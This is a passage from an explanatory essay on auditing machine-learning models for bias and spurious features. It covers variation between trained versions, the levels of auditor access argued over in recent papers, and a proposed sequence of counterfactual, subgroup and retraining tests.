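A model that does not link the profession with either sex should score about zero. The researchers then correlated these scores with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, although performance on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. More accurate versions were barely more likely to have strong gender associations.

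The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics. The versions performed similarly on images from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a type that was missing from it. Ten versions of a skin-disease model also differed in accuracy on some skin types, but this evidence is weaker because small samples could explain the variation for most skin types.

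These results are a reason not to rely on ordinary accuracy, but they do not count against behavioural tests. The comparison of "woman" with "man" is a counterfactual test, and it revealed the differences. A test result for one trained model may not hold for the next version.

Variation between versions can also help a developer choose a remedy. If every version relies on the distractor, the problem is probably in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in those data, so any highly accurate model would have used them. If some versions rely on the distractor less than others, the developer can pick one of those, often without losing accuracy.

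### How much access does an auditor need?

There is a good case that behavioural tests suffice for a named attribute that a tester can edit, because counterfactual pairs directly measure whether the attribute changes decisions. The objections are that these tests may miss combinations of attributes and attributes the auditor did not name, and that developers may prepare for the test.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

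- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each answer.
- White-box access includes the weights and internal activity, and allows the auditor to finetune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they choose. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test cases could also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying problem. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run their own analyses on the model without being able to copy its weights.

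In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Queries give an auditor definite facts about the system, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. The same test also works on any design, costs relatively little to repeat, and does not expose proprietary technology. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show whether a developer followed good practice.

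Cen and Alur propose deciding on further access by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the program does not discriminate, and works out what evidence would be strong enough to overturn it. That determines what the developer must provide. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. The two papers agree that queries alone can be inadequate and differ mainly on how much more access an auditor should get by default.

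An auditor looking for distractors can use a model's probabilities to find an attribute that weakens a decision without reversing it, which a yes-or-no answer would hide. With the training data, the auditor can count how often each attribute occurs with each label and see which combinations are missing. There is less reason to inspect the model's weights, at least with the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, because those methods rarely exposed a distractor that nobody had named. The auditor still needs the weights to measure what the model encodes and to finetune it.

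### An order for the tests

Researchers developed many of these tests in separate fields, as *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit that combines several of them for medical images, points out. An auditor could begin with the cheapest and use each result to decide what to do next:

| Test | Minimum access | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on unchanged cases | Queries | "The program's answers vary by chance" | "Differences after an edit come from the edit" |
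| Counterfactual pairs | Queries | "Changing this attribute changes decisions" | "Any average gap is probably below a stated size" |
| Accuracy on rare combinations | Queries and labelled cases | "The program makes more errors on this combination" | "We found no large gap in the combinations we tested" |
| Subgroup search and explanations | Labelled cases for the search, usually weights for explanations | "This attribute needs a test of its own" | "The search suggested no further attributes" |
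| Retraining | Training data and the training process | "Models trained this way rely on the attribute" | "Fairness did not depend on it over the range we tested" |

The repeated runs come first because the auditor needs them to interpret any later difference. Counterfactual pairs then test every attribute the auditor can name and edit. If decisions differ in 5.8% of 1,000 pairs but the differences cancel out, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the average gap is below about 1.5 percentage points.

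The auditor next measures accuracy on rare combinations, which can reveal errors linked to attributes that nobody can edit. If that accuracy is low, or if complaints suggest a problem that the auditor cannot identify, a subgroup search and explanations can suggest candidate attributes. The auditor then tests each one with counterfactual pairs or new labelled cases.

Retraining comes last because it costs the most and usually requires the developer's cooperation. It is worth doing when the auditor has found a gap and the developer needs to know whether removing the attribute would close it. After any repair, the auditor has to repeat the earlier tests on the new model, and the employer should recheck the results on its own applicants.
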